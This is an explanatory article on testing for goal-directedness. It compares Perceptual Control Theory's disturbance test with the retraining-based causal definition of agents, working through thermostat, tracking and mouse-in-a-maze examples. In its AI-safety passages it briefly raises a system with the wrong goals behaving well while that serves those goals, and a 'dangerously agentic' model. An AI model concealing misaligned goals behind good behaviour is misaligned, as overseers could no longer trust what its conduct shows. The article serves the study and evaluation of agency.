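# Feedback control within an episode and adaptation through retraining as evidence of agency

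## What does it mean to look for a goal by interfering with a system?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, agency often means goal-directedness. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agents using the mathematics of cause and effect, define it as "acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction", and they count bacteria, football teams and governments as examples. A system can have a goal in this sense whether or not it is conscious.

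*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have no established method for deciding whether an AI system has a goal, or which goal it has. In two proposed methods, the experimenter changes something and observes how the system responds. One comes from Perceptual Control Theory, a psychological theory on which organisms act to keep what they perceive close to an internal standard. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) surveys the theory. The other method uses the causal definition of agents that *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes for AI safety. The two methods differ over what to change and how long the system gets to respond, and they give opposite answers for some systems.

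### Why watching is not enough

Kenton and colleagues use the example of a rock stuck in a water pipe that happens to be exactly the right size to block it. The rock reduces the flow about as well as any object chosen for the purpose, but its fit is an accident. In a wider pipe, the same rock would let the water past.

The same difficulty arises for any behaviour, because someone can always write down a goal that the behaviour serves perfectly. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximises a utility function that awards 1 whenever the creature does what it in fact does. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note that one could credit a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° with the goal of doing so, and a rock with the goal of convincing everybody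 that it is a rock. They also recall an old result about reward functions, which score each outcome by how much an agent values it. A reward function that assigns zero to everything is consistent with every behaviour, since no action is then worse than any other.

An observer chooses a goal of this kind to fit behaviour they have already seen. Such a goal predicts nothing, because the same method would have produced a fitting goal whatever the system had done.

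A heated room raises the same problem. If the weather is cold and steady and a thermometer on the wall reads 20 °C all week, the room may have a thermostat that turns the heater on when the temperature drops below 20 °C and off when it rises above. Or the heater may run at a fixed power that happens to match the heat leaking out through the walls, in which case it is like the rock in the pipe. Even a year of readings could not distinguish the two if the weather never changed.

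Real weather changes, so a longer record would sometimes solve the problem, but not always. A heater on a timer that runs only at night doesn't sense temperature. But because nights are colder than days, its record will still show more heating when it is cold outside, much as it would with a thermostat.

### Changing something and watching the response

Intervening in a system means setting one of its conditions oneself, rather than just recording what happens under whatever conditions arise. If the experimenter opens a window at noon, the heater on the timer stays off and the fixed heater carries on as before, so both rooms get colder. The thermostat turns its heater on, and if the heater is strong enough, the room returns to about 20 °C. Because the experimenter chose when to open the window, neither the time of day nor the season can explain the difference.

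The idea is older than control engineering. The psychologist William James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. With nothing in the way, both take the straight path. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card forever. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo soon climbs it or finds a way round. For Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". He drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog at the bottom of a pail. Under an inverted jar, the bubbles lodge against the glass, while the frog explores, swims back down and comes out round the rim.

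James took this flexibility as a mark of mind. Marken uses the parable to make a narrower point in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, a book in the tradition of Perceptual Control Theory. He argues that looking goal-oriented cannot be the criterion of purpose, because the filings look just as goal-oriented as Romeo until the obstacle arrives. He faults Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, early writers on cybernetics, for using that criterion in 1943. This seems a little harsh, since they also held that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour along the way.

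An obstacle can reveal which goal a system has, as well as whether it has one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a maze that takes a shortest path to a square *x* from wherever it starts. Either only *x* rewards the agent, or a second square, *y*, gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through *y* whenever a shortest path to *x* allows. Both explanations fit the behaviour equally well, so the experimenter moves the walls. In one altered maze, the agent's route shows that *y* is worth something to it. In another, where *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, the agent goes to *y*, which gives some information about how much each is worth.

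Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment without restriction can recover the rewards as precisely as they like from a small number of experiments, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of locations. But in simulations on a 10 × 10 grid where the largest reward was 10, the best method using a single maze misjudged at least one square by more than 5 on average. Some ambiguity remains after any number of experiments, because doubling all the rewards or adding the same amount to each doesn't change the agent's choices, and an agent indifferent to everything might have behaved the same way by chance.

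The proof also assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every maze. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any *R*, some planner connects the two, such as one that ignores *R* and produces that behaviour regardless. Preferring simple explanations does not settle which *R* is right, because an agent that pursues *R* sensibly acts exactly like one that pursues the opposite of *R* perfectly backwards, and the two descriptions are about equally complex. Observing the agent in more environments does not settle it either, since a strange enough planner can account for anything the agent does in them.

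An experimenter who interferes with a system still has to assume something about how goals lead to actions. Perceptual Control Theory assumes that a system with a goal opposes whatever pushes it away from that goal. The causal definition assumes that such a system would adopt a different policy if it could learn that its actions had different effects. The rock in the pipe meets neither standard, because when the pipe widens, the rock neither moves to close the gap nor grows to fit. Arghal and colleagues list the conditions that experiments like Amin and Singh's need in order to identify a goal, including that the agent observes everything relevant and keeps exactly the same goal in new environments. They doubt that agents built on language models meet those conditions.

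### Episodes, policies and training

An *episode* is one continuous run of a system in its environment, from a start to an end or a reset, such as a game of chess or one trip through a maze. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heater on below 20 °C and off above that. In a maze, the policy might be an arrow in every square showing which way to move. A neural network's policy depends on its *weights*, the numbers that determine which output it gives for each input.

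*Training* is the process that sets the weights. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the system goes through many episodes and collects a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Once the developers stop adjusting the weights, the trained policy is called a *frozen policy*. *Retraining* means running the training process again, here under some altered condition, so that the weights can change.

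A frozen policy can still produce varied behaviour. The thermostat's rule never changes, yet the heater goes on and off all day. Abel and colleagues argue that whether to call this adaptation is partly a matter of choice. We can count any change in a system's output as adaptation, or we can say that a system that always gives the same response to the same input has not adapted. The Perceptual Control Theory test checks for a change in what the system does, while the causal definition checks for a change in its rule.

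This difference also matters for the maze. Amin and Singh's agent is optimal in each new maze, so it must either see where the walls are now or have time to learn their positions. A policy that memorized the old maze and then stopped learning could keep walking into a new wall indefinitely, much as the filings keep pressing against the card.

### Two changes to a heated room

The experimenter can interfere with the heated room in two different ways. The first is to let in cold air. This is a *disturbance*, an outside influence on a quantity that the system's own actions also affect. Switching on the heater still warms the room as it did before, but the thermostat keeps it on for longer to offset the cold air.

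Or she can rewire the heater so that it cools the room. If the reading then slips to 19.9 °C, the thermostat switches the unit on, which lowers the reading further. The thermostat therefore leaves the unit on, and the room keeps cooling until the unit can cool it no more. Kenton and colleagues observe that an existing thermostat will not adapt to this change, though its designers would probably have built it differently had they known about it. A person living in the room could cope with both the open window and the rewiring, once they had worked out what the switch now did.

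In Perceptual Control Theory, experimenters look for a system's goal with the *test for the controlled variable*. They pick a quantity that the system may be keeping at some level and disturb it during a single episode. If the system's actions cancel the disturbance, the system probably controls that quantity, and the level it keeps it at is its goal.

Kenton and colleagues propose a *causal definition of agents*, under which a system is an agent if it would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. For most trained systems, checking this requires a *retraining test*. The experimenter changes the effects of the system's actions, retrains it under those conditions, and compares the new policy with the old one.

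Powers and colleagues illustrate the test for the controlled variable with beavers. One hypothesis is that a beaver builds its dam to quiet the noise of running water. When researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker near some beavers, the beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker. This held back no water, so the result is hard to explain if the beavers were responding only to the water level. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the causal definition with a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably charge a different price.

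The beavers respond to the loudspeaker directly, whereas the firm first has to learn that its market has changed. Other responses can take far longer. MacDermott and colleagues contrast a person who notices the cold and puts on a coat with a species that evolves warmer fur.

However, a system won't necessarily respond quickly to disturbances and slowly to changes in the effects of its actions. James reports an experiment on headless frogs. When acid is put on a frog's right knee, the frog wipes it away with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use its left foot instead. The amputation permanently changes what a movement of the right leg can achieve, yet the frog finds another means within the same episode. This behaviour is consistent with the frog adopting a new policy, but also with its having a single policy that already covered the loss of a foot.

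The choice of test matters in practice for AI because the policy that developers deploy may pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Disturbing the deployed policy gives evidence about that policy, while retraining gives evidence about the training process and what it would have produced under other conditions. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs the first kind of evidence, at least to begin with. MacDermott and colleagues cite the need to evaluate whether a particular model is "dangerously agentic" as one reason to study agency, because a goal-directed system whose goals conflict with human interests could become a capable adversary.

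Ordinary performance tests don't settle which goals a system has. As Arghal and colleagues note, a system with the wrong goals could behave well as long as good behaviour served those goals, and a system that fails at a task may simply lack the ability. Inability can also explain a failure when we interfere with the system. If a working thermostat controls a heater too weak to make up for an open window, the room will stay cold even with the dial set to 20 °C.

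## How does Perceptual Control Theory find a goal within one episode?

William Powers, who originated Perceptual Control Theory, argued in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) that the regularities in behaviour are more likely to lie in what an organism senses than in what it does. He thought psychologists, who usually measure actions, were looking for purpose in the wrong place. A driver on a gusty day steers differently on every trip, but the view of the road through the windscreen stays much the same.

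Powers and colleagues describe a computer demonstration of this idea. A person uses a mouse to steer a white dot around the four sides of a red square. The program distorts the link between mouse and dot so that tracing the square requires moving the mouse in an almost perfect circle. People have the impression that their hand is following a square, even after they learn that it isn't. They are controlling the position of the dot they see, and their hand makes whatever movements keep the dot on the square.

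In Perceptual Control Theory, a system's goal is its *reference value*, the level at which it keeps what it perceives. This offers a way around an old puzzle about purpose, which Marken traces back to James. Reaching a goal happens after the actions that lead to it, so it can't cause them. But the reference value is a signal already present in the system, which compares its perception with that signal the whole time it is running.

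A person sets a thermostat's reference value by turning a dial. According to Powers, organisms have no such dial on the outside, so an experimenter has to infer the value from behaviour. He complained that engineers who studied pilots and gunners had missed this. In their experiments, a subject kept a cursor next to a fixed mark, and the engineers called any gap between the two an error. But a subject who prefers to hold the cursor slightly above the mark is making no error by her own standard. To change her reference value, the experimenter can only stop the experiment and persuade her to aim somewhere else.

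### The loop in a heated room

Suppose that the thermostat can vary the heater's power smoothly, rather than just switching it on and off. Let *q* be the temperature of the room and *d* the temperature it would settle at with no heating, which we can take to be the temperature outside. If the heater adds *o* degrees, then

*q* = *o* + *d*

The thermostat compares *q* with the reference value *r* and sets the heater in proportion to the shortfall:

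*o* = *G*(*r* − *q*)

Here *G* is the *loop gain*, the number of degrees the heater adds for each degree by which the room falls short. The heater affects the room's temperature while the room's temperature affects the heater, so we have to solve the two equations together. Substituting the second into the first gives *q* = *Gr* − *Gq* + *d*, and collecting the terms in *q* gives

*q* = (*Gr* + *d*)/(1 + *G*)

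With a reference value of 20 °C and a gain of 50, the room settles at 1010/51, or 19.80 °C, when it is 10 °C outside. If the temperature outside drops to 0 °C, the room settles at 1000/51, or 19.61 °C. The room cools by only about 0.2 degrees because the heater now adds 19.61 degrees instead of 9.80. It would have cooled by 10 degrees if the heater's output had been fixed.

The room never quite reaches 20 °C, since the heater needs some shortfall in order to run. A higher gain makes the shortfall smaller:

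| Loop gain | Room when it is 10 °C outside | Room when it is 0 °C outside | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.33 °C | 16.67 °C | 1.67 degrees |
| 50 | 19.80 °C | 19.61 °C | 0.20 degrees |
| 500 | 19.98 °C | 19.96 °C | 0.02 degrees |

Powers and colleagues derive an equation of the same form for what any such system perceives, and call it the most important equation in the theory. Powers estimated that practised people doing a simple tracking task have a loop gain of at least 30, which would leave about 3% of a disturbance uncancelled.

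The algebra gives the temperature at which the room settles, but not how it gets there. Suppose both the room and the outside air are at 10 °C. If the heater jumped straight to the output the formula gives before the thermostat took its next reading, it would add 500 degrees. The thermostat would then read 510 °C, and the formula would give 24,500 degrees of cooling. Powers showed that psychologists get similarly absurd results if they divide a feedback loop into a stimulus, a response and then another stimulus. His remedy was to move the output only a fraction of the way towards its calculated value at each step. For this room, any fraction below 2/51, or about 4%, lets the temperature settle at exactly the value the algebra gives. Real heaters and muscles also take time to respond, so an experimenter has to wait for the loop to settle before judging whether it has cancelled a disturbance.

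The equations also show why studying only actions can mislead. Solving for the heater gives *o* = *G*(*r* − *d*)/(1 + *G*), which is close to *r* − *d* whenever the gain is high. On a freezing day, doubling the gain from 50 to 100 raises what the heater adds only from 19.61 to 19.80 degrees. Someone who recorded only the weather and the heater would find a very regular relationship and might attribute it to the thermostat, although it mostly reflects how heat gets in and out of the room.

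Powers called this mistake the *behavioural illusion* and produced it in the laboratory. Subjects used a handle to hold a cursor still against a disturbance. When he changed the relationship between handle and cursor from linear to curved, their hand movements followed the inverse of that curve, and most of them did not notice the change.

### Testing for the controlled variable

In the *test for the controlled variable*, the experimenter therefore looks for a quantity that hardly changes. She starts with a guess, for instance that the system in the heated room keeps the air at 20 °C. She then works out what a disturbance would do if nothing opposed it. If the temperature outside fell from 10 to 0 °C, the air in the room would cool by 10 degrees. She measures a change of 0.2 degrees, so she keeps the guess. If the air had cooled by close to 10 degrees, she would have rejected the guess and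 tried another.

Unlike in most experiments, a disturbance that has almost no effect is the result the experimenter hopes for here. This could happen for many reasons unrelated to control, such as a neighbour lighting a stove on the other side of the wall, so the experimenter checks that the system's own action opposed the disturbance. In this case the heater's contribution rose by 9.8 degrees, which explains why the temperature barely changed.

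She also checks that the system must perceive the variable to control it. If she seals the thermostat's sensor in a small box kept at 20 °C, the thermostat registers no shortfall, so the heater stays off and the room cools to the outside temperature.

Her guess may still be slightly wrong. Suppose it is 10 °C outside and she shines a lamp on the sensor, warming it by 3 degrees without warming the air. The heater cuts back until the air is at 16.86 °C and the sensor at 19.86 °C, whereas a system that controlled the air temperature would keep the air near 20 °C. She should revise her guess, because the system controls the temperature of its sensor. The air had stayed near 20 °C only because it was normally as warm as the sensor. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, recommends repeating this process until the guessed variable stays stable under every disturbance that ought to have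 changed it, and even then accepting the guess only tentatively.

Powers quantified the test in an experiment with four cursors. A separate random disturbance moved each cursor up and down on a screen, and a single handle also moved all four, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. He asked the subject to choose one cursor and hold it steady. She could see and affect all four, so an observer could not identify her choice from what she saw or affected.

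For each cursor, Powers compared two variances, which measure how widely a quantity fluctuates. The expected variance is what the cursor would show if the hand moved independently of the disturbance, so that the variances of their two influences added up. The observed variance is the cursor's actual variance. For the room with a gain of 50, slow changes in the weather would make the expected variance about 5,100 times the observed one. For a room with a fixed heater, the ratio would be 1.

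Powers converted the two variances into a "stability factor", which is 0 when there is no control and becomes more negative as control improves. Controlled cursors typically scored between −4 and −9. Uncontrolled ones scored between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to 0 in runs of ten minutes. Control stopped when he covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, but covering the others made no difference.

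These numbers mean little unless the disturbances are unpredictable. If the only disturbance were the cycle of day and night, the heater on a timer would look like a weak thermostat. Powers first used smooth, regular disturbances. After a critic suggested that his subjects were memorising them, he switched to a random-number routine that repeated only after 37,000 hours.

In these experiments, the handle's position normally correlated above .99 with the disturbance, which subjects could not see, and below .1 with the cursor, which they could see and were controlling. A researcher who looked for the cause of the hand's movements by keeping only the strong correlations would therefore discard the cursor, even though it was the only thing on the screen guiding the hand.

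Powers asked practised subjects to hold something steady and reported typical runs. His results are good evidence that the test can recover a goal a person has agreed to adopt, but much weaker evidence for his wider view that behaviour in general consists of controlling perceptions.

### Finding out what people control

Marken compared the test with watching. Three cartoon figures moved around a screen, each under its own disturbance, and his mouse moved all three at once. He deliberately steered one along an arbitrary path. A program used the latest 200 measurements to find the figure whose position had the lowest correlation with its own disturbance, while an observer tried to name the figure first. Of six observers, each given 20 trials, four did no better than chance (one in three) and two were right about 65% of the time. The program had access to the disturbances, which the observers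 couldn't see, but an experimenter who creates the disturbances has the same advantage.

Another of Marken's experiments shows that the obvious guess about what someone is controlling can be wrong even in a very simple task. A target moves up and down, and the participant uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with it. She might be controlling the vertical distance between the two or the angle of a line joining them, since both are zero when the cursor is level with the target. Marken varied the horizontal gap between target and cursor, up to 980 pixels (20 cm). If the cursor is 10 pixels too low, the line tilts by almost 6 degrees across a gap of 100 pixels, but by only 0.6 degrees across 980. A wider gap should therefore make her tracking less accurate if she controls the angle, but make no difference if she controls the distance.

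Two participants each completed ten one-minute trials, at five gaps and two levels of difficulty. Both tracked less accurately as the gap widened. Marken ran simulated control systems through the same trials and calculated how closely their accuracy matched the participants' across the gaps. The squared correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match, averaged .99 for simulations controlling the angle and .51 for those controlling the distance.

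The distance hypothesis could still be right if people see the distance less clearly across a wide gap. Marken tested this by making the distance simulation ignore errors below a threshold, which he fitted separately at different gaps. The simulation then matched human accuracy about as well as an angle simulation with a little random noise, but the angle simulation still came closer to the moment-by-moment movements of the human cursors. The angle is therefore the better guess for these two participants, one of whom had written the tracking program. This use of the test is looser than the one in the heated room, because the participants could not cancel the effect of the gap and the conclusion depends on which simulation fits better.

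Researchers have long argued about how baseball fielders catch fly balls. A fielder might run to keep the ball's path straight in her field of view, its image moving at a steady speed, or its image from accelerating. These possible goals are hard to tell apart because an image that moves at a steady speed is not accelerating.

Marken demonstrated the test on a simulated fielder whose goals he had programmed. The fielder controlled how fast the ball rose in its view and how far the ball strayed to the left or right of its line of gaze. The balls it chased traced nearly straight lines, although nothing in the program kept them straight. Marken then pushed a ball from side to side in flight, using unrealistically large pushes so that the effects would be easy to see. The sideways part of the ball's path had a correlation of .98 with the pushes, which showed that the fielder was not controlling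 straightness. The ball's sideways distance from the line of gaze had a correlation of −.01 with the pushes, so the test correctly identified this distance as a controlled variable.

The evidence from living catchers is less clear. Shaffer and colleagues had dogs chase Frisbees, which swerve in flight, and the Frisbees' paths as seen by the dogs were far from straight. Marken concluded that dogs do not control straightness, whereas Shaffer's group proposed that they keep the path straight for one stretch at a time. In a later study of people chasing toy helicopters, a simulation that controlled the speed of the helicopter's image accounted for 93% of the variance in the pursuers' movements, compared with 75% for one that controlled the image's acceleration. Marken thinks this result strongly favours speed but wants more tests with other disturbances. He suggests using virtual reality to disturb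 one candidate variable at a time.

### A marble in a bowl

A marble at the bottom of a bowl also returns to the same place after a nudge. Marken objects to theories that treat intentional behaviour like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, but the marble and the heated room respond to disturbances in similar ways. If a steady sideways force *F* pushes on the marble, it climbs until the slope pushes back equally hard. For small pushes, it comes to rest at a distance *F*/*k* from the centre, where *k* is larger for a more sharply curved bowl. In the heated room, a change in the weather moves the temperature by that change divided by 1 + *G*. In both cases the disturbance has a limited effect, which gets smaller as *k* or *G* increases.

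The marble and the room differ in whether the result matches what we would predict if the system did nothing. Suppose the inside of the bowl is part of a sphere with a radius of 10 cm, and the push equals a tenth of the marble's weight. Ordinary mechanics predicts that the marble will come to rest about 1 cm from the centre, and it does, so no action by the marble is needed to explain the result. In the room, the physics of heat loss predicts a drop of 10 degrees, but the experimenter finds a drop of 0.2.

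The marble also rolls back using only the energy from the push, while the heater draws on a separate supply. In living things, as Powers and colleagues point out, very weak nerve signals can produce hundreds of pounds of muscle force. The marble has no sensor, so nobody can stop it from returning to the centre by blocking one.

An experimenter who wrongly predicts the effect of a disturbance may still mistake passive stability for control. For example, a cellar with thick stone walls stays cool through a hot week. If she assumed the walls were thin, she would expect a large rise in temperature, find a small one, and might conclude that a thermostat was controlling it. She should discover her mistake when she looks for the action that cooled the cellar and the sensor that guided it, and finds neither.

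### Where the test can fail

The test needs a disturbance large enough to make competing explanations predict different behaviour. Marken ran a task in which a cursor turned blue or yellow and the participant moved it to an upper or a lower target accordingly. He compared a trigger model, in which the colour set off a hand movement, with a control model, in which the colour set a reference value for the cursor's position. Without a disturbance, the two models predicted the same behaviour, and each accounted for 91% of the variance in the hand's movements. When Marken added a disturbance that pushed the cursor around, the trigger model accounted for only 47% of the variance, against 87% for the control model.

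A disturbance can also be too strong, like an open window in a room with a weak heater, or it can push in the wrong direction. If it is 25 °C outside, a thermostat that can only heat will leave the room at 25 °C, and an experimenter who tested only in summer would conclude that nothing controlled the temperature. In Marken's human example, someone who wants little intimacy with an acquaintance won't react when the acquaintance is distant, but may well back away if the acquaintance tries to get closer.

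Systems that pursue a goal without feedback are a harder problem for the test. Suppose a heater's only sensor is outdoors, and it always warms the room by the difference between 20 °C and the outside temperature. As the weather cools from 10 to 0 °C, this heater keeps the room at exactly 20 °C, which is better than the thermostat does. But if guests' body heat adds 3 degrees, the room warms to 23 °C and the heater does not respond. By the test, then, the heater does not control the room's temperature. That correctly describes the mechanism, but it would be strange to conclude that the heater had nothing to do with keeping the room at 20 °C. The same goes for a dart player, who can't correct the dart once it has left her hand.

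It can be hard to tell whether feedback is involved at all. The ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose uses her bill to roll an egg back to her nest, and completes the movement even if someone takes the egg away halfway through. They thought the goose was following a fixed pattern of action. Marken suggests that she is controlling the pressure of the egg against her bill and keeps pulling to try to restore it. Removing the egg can't settle the question, because she can't restore the pressure without it and so would keep pulling on either account. Pushing the egg slightly sideways would be more informative, since she could correct for that.

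Some goals don't come up during an episode. In another version of the experiment with four cursors, Powers invited subjects to hold some other aspect of the display constant, such as the difference in height between two cursors or the alignment of three cursors in a straight line. He counted at least 16 aspects that a person could control, but only one at a time because there was only one handle. While a subject kept two cursors level, nothing in her behaviour indicated which aspect she would choose next.

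A goal can also serve a higher goal. Powers and colleagues propose that organisms contain layers of control loops, with higher loops setting the reference values of lower ones. In their example, a person pressing a doorbell may be visiting Aunt Mary or promoting a candidate in an election. If someone bumps the caller's arm, the finger will probably return to the button in either case, which shows only that the caller means to ring the bell. To learn why, the experimenter has to disturb something that matters to only one kind of caller. She could mention that Aunt Mary has moved away and see whether the caller leaves. If the episode ends before anyone says this or opens the door, the visitor and the canvasser will have behaved the same way.

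## How does the causal definition identify an agent?

In the test for the controlled variable, the experimenter keeps the system's rule the same and measures how the system responds to a disturbance. Kenton and colleagues ask instead whether the rule would have been different if the world had been. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents are systems "moved by reasons". For example, the profit a firm expects from a price is its reason for charging that price.

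Kenton and colleagues contrast their definition with a 2018 proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, under which a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described much more briefly by naming its goal. That test depends only on what the system actually does, so the rock in the pipe could qualify as an agent. The test also works poorly for very simple agents, such as a system that only chooses between left and right, because their behaviour is already too short to compress.

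### A mouse on ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a probability *p* = 0.75 of reaching the side it chose and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's *utility*, a number for how much an outcome is worth to an agent, is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

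A *causal graph* is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows for the causal links between them. An arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second, or its probabilities, while every other variable stayed the same. Let *D* be the direction the mouse chooses, *X* the square where it ends up, and *U* whether it gets the cheese. The graph is then

*D* → *X* → *U*

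There is no arrow straight from *D* to *U*, because the choice of direction affects the cheese only through where the mouse ends up.

A mouse that goes right can find the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or it can slip to the left and find the cheese there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Together these make 0.70. In general, the chance of finding the cheese by going right is

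*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

and the chance of finding it by going left is 1 minus this.

| *p* (mouse ends up where it chose) | *q* (cheese is on the right) | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
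| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

Going right is better when *p* and *q* are both above one half or both below it. The best choice therefore becomes left if the cheese is usually on the left, or if the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If both happen, going right is still best, so an experimenter who made both changes at once would see no response even from a mouse that always made the best choice. She would also see none if she only lowered *q* from 0.9 to 0.6. As with disturbances, she has to choose a change that gives the system a reason to behave differently.

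### Variables and the mechanisms behind them

The direction, the position and the cheese are *object-level variables*, which take a value in each episode. The numbers *p* and *q* don't belong to any particular episode, and Kenton and colleagues give them nodes of their own. Each object-level variable has one *mechanism variable*, which determines how it depends on its causes. The slipperiness *p* is the mechanism for the mouse's position, the cheese's usual place *q* is the mechanism for finding the cheese, and the mouse's policy is the mechanism for its direction. A graph with both kinds of variable is a *mechanised causal graph*. Kenton and colleagues adapted it from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), where the graph shows how each player's strategy depends on the rules of the game and on the other players' strategies.

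An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. She could pick up the mouse during one episode and put it down on the right, which changes its position but leaves the floor as slippery as before. Or she could scatter grit on the ice, which raises *p* in every episode from then on. In the heated room, letting in cold air was an object-level intervention, and rewiring the heater was a mechanism intervention.

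Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions by whether they come before or after the players choose their policies. Players can take a *pre-policy* intervention into account when choosing, but after a *post-policy* intervention they keep their policies even if these no longer make sense. Kenton and colleagues treat mechanism interventions as pre-policy and object-level interventions as post-policy. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to cases where some players know about an intervention and others don't.

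*Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who turns on a sprinkler to make his grass green. If someone replaced his lawn with a grass that needs less water, he might water it less. His watering policy depends on the mechanism for the lawn's greenness, which is how the grass responds to water.

Physical mechanisms usually don't depend on one another in this way. Kenton and colleagues cite the law that relates air temperature to altitude, which is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. The mouse's policy does depend on other mechanisms. If the cheese moves to the left for good and the mouse finds out, it changes its policy, so the graph needs an arrow from *q* to the policy. It also needs one from *p*. Kenton and colleagues identify agents by looking for arrows like these between mechanisms.

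The new arrows point the opposite way from the ones in the first graph. The mouse's direction affects whether it finds the cheese, while the cheese's usual place affects the rule the mouse uses to pick a direction. MacDermott and colleagues call this "backwards causality", but the causes still come before their effects, because the mouse learned in earlier episodes where the cheese tends to be.

### Learning over many episodes

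A change to a mechanism is a fair test only if the system can learn of it. An experimenter can tell a person that the cheese has moved, but a mouse has to find out from experience. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine placing the mouse in the same three squares repeatedly, and they assume that it adjusts its policy based only on earlier episodes. The experimenter intervenes on a mechanism by making the same change in every episode. She measures the policy by counting the mouse's choices over many episodes (strictly, infinitely many) after its learning has converged, meaning that its policy has stopped changing.

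Suppose she moves the cheese to the left and watches only the next ten episodes. A mouse that has always gone right will probably keep doing so for a while, so she would wrongly conclude that its policy doesn't depend on where the cheese is. If she stopped halfway through the learning, her result would depend on how fast the mouse learns as well as on what it is trying to get. Waiting for the policy to converge avoids both problems, but it may take a long time. An arrow from the cheese to the policy means that the cheese's location affects the policy that learning would eventually produce, and the definition sets no limit on how long that learning may take.

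Kenton and colleagues show where such an arrow comes from with a *bandit*, a decision problem named after slot machines. In each round, a learner picks an arm and receives a reward. Call the arm and the reward *X*₁ and *U*₁ in round 1, and *X*₂ and *U*₂ in round 2. The learner's policy in round 2 depends on what happened in round 1, so there is a causal chain:

payout rates in round 1 → *U*₁ → policy in round 2

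Every arrow in this chain points forward in time. To turn the chain into a mechanised causal graph, Kenton and colleagues first marginalise *X*₁ and *U*₁, which means removing them while keeping the effects that passed through them. This leaves a direct arrow from the payout rates in round 1 to the policy in round 2. They then merge the payout rates of the two rounds into one node, and the two policies into another. Observing the merged policy means looking at the policy in round 2, while intervening on the merged payout rates means setting them in both rounds. The resulting graph has an arrow from the arm to the reward and an arrow from the payout rates to the policy.

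For example, suppose the learner tries arm A in round 1, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise switches to arm B. If A pays 80% of the time, the learner picks A in round 2 with probability 0.8. If the experimenter lowers A's payout rate to 20% in both rounds, that probability falls to 0.2, so the policy depends on the payout rates. But if she lowers the rate only in round 2, the learner still picks A with probability 0.8, because round 1 gave it no evidence of the change.

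Over many rounds, a good learner would settle on the better arm. But a learner that has settled on A and no longer tries B will never discover that B now pays more. The experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the payout rates from the first round, so that the learner explores both arms under the new rates. The retraining test applies the same method to a trained AI system.

### What the mouse wants and what it merely uses

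The mouse's policy depends on both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about the ice only because slipping affects whether it gets the cheese. To separate goals from means, Kenton and colleagues single out some of the arrows between mechanisms as *terminal edges*. The test involves cutting a variable off from its causes with a lasting change that the agent can learn about. An arrow from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

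- *V*'s mechanism still responds to *W*'s mechanism after the experimenter has cut off everything that *W* directly affects from *W*.
- *V*'s mechanism no longer responds to *W*'s mechanism after she has cut off everything that *V* directly affects from *V*.

The arrow from the cheese's usual place to the mouse's policy is a terminal edge because it meets both conditions. The first holds because nothing in the graph lies downstream of getting the cheese, so there is nothing to cut. To test the second, the experimenter can make the mouse's position independent of the direction it chooses by setting *p* to 0.5. The mouse then finds the cheese half the time whichever way it goes and wherever the cheese tends to be. Moving the cheese therefore gives the mouse no reason to change its policy, so the second condition also holds.

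The arrow from the slipperiness to the policy fails the first condition. Setting *q* to 0.5 makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then has a 0.5 chance of finding the cheese in either direction, however slippery the floor is, so it stops adapting to the ice. Its position is therefore only a means to the cheese. If the mouse also liked the right-hand square for its warmth, it would keep adapting to the ice after this change. That arrow would be a terminal edge too, and the mouse's position would count as something it wants for its own sake.

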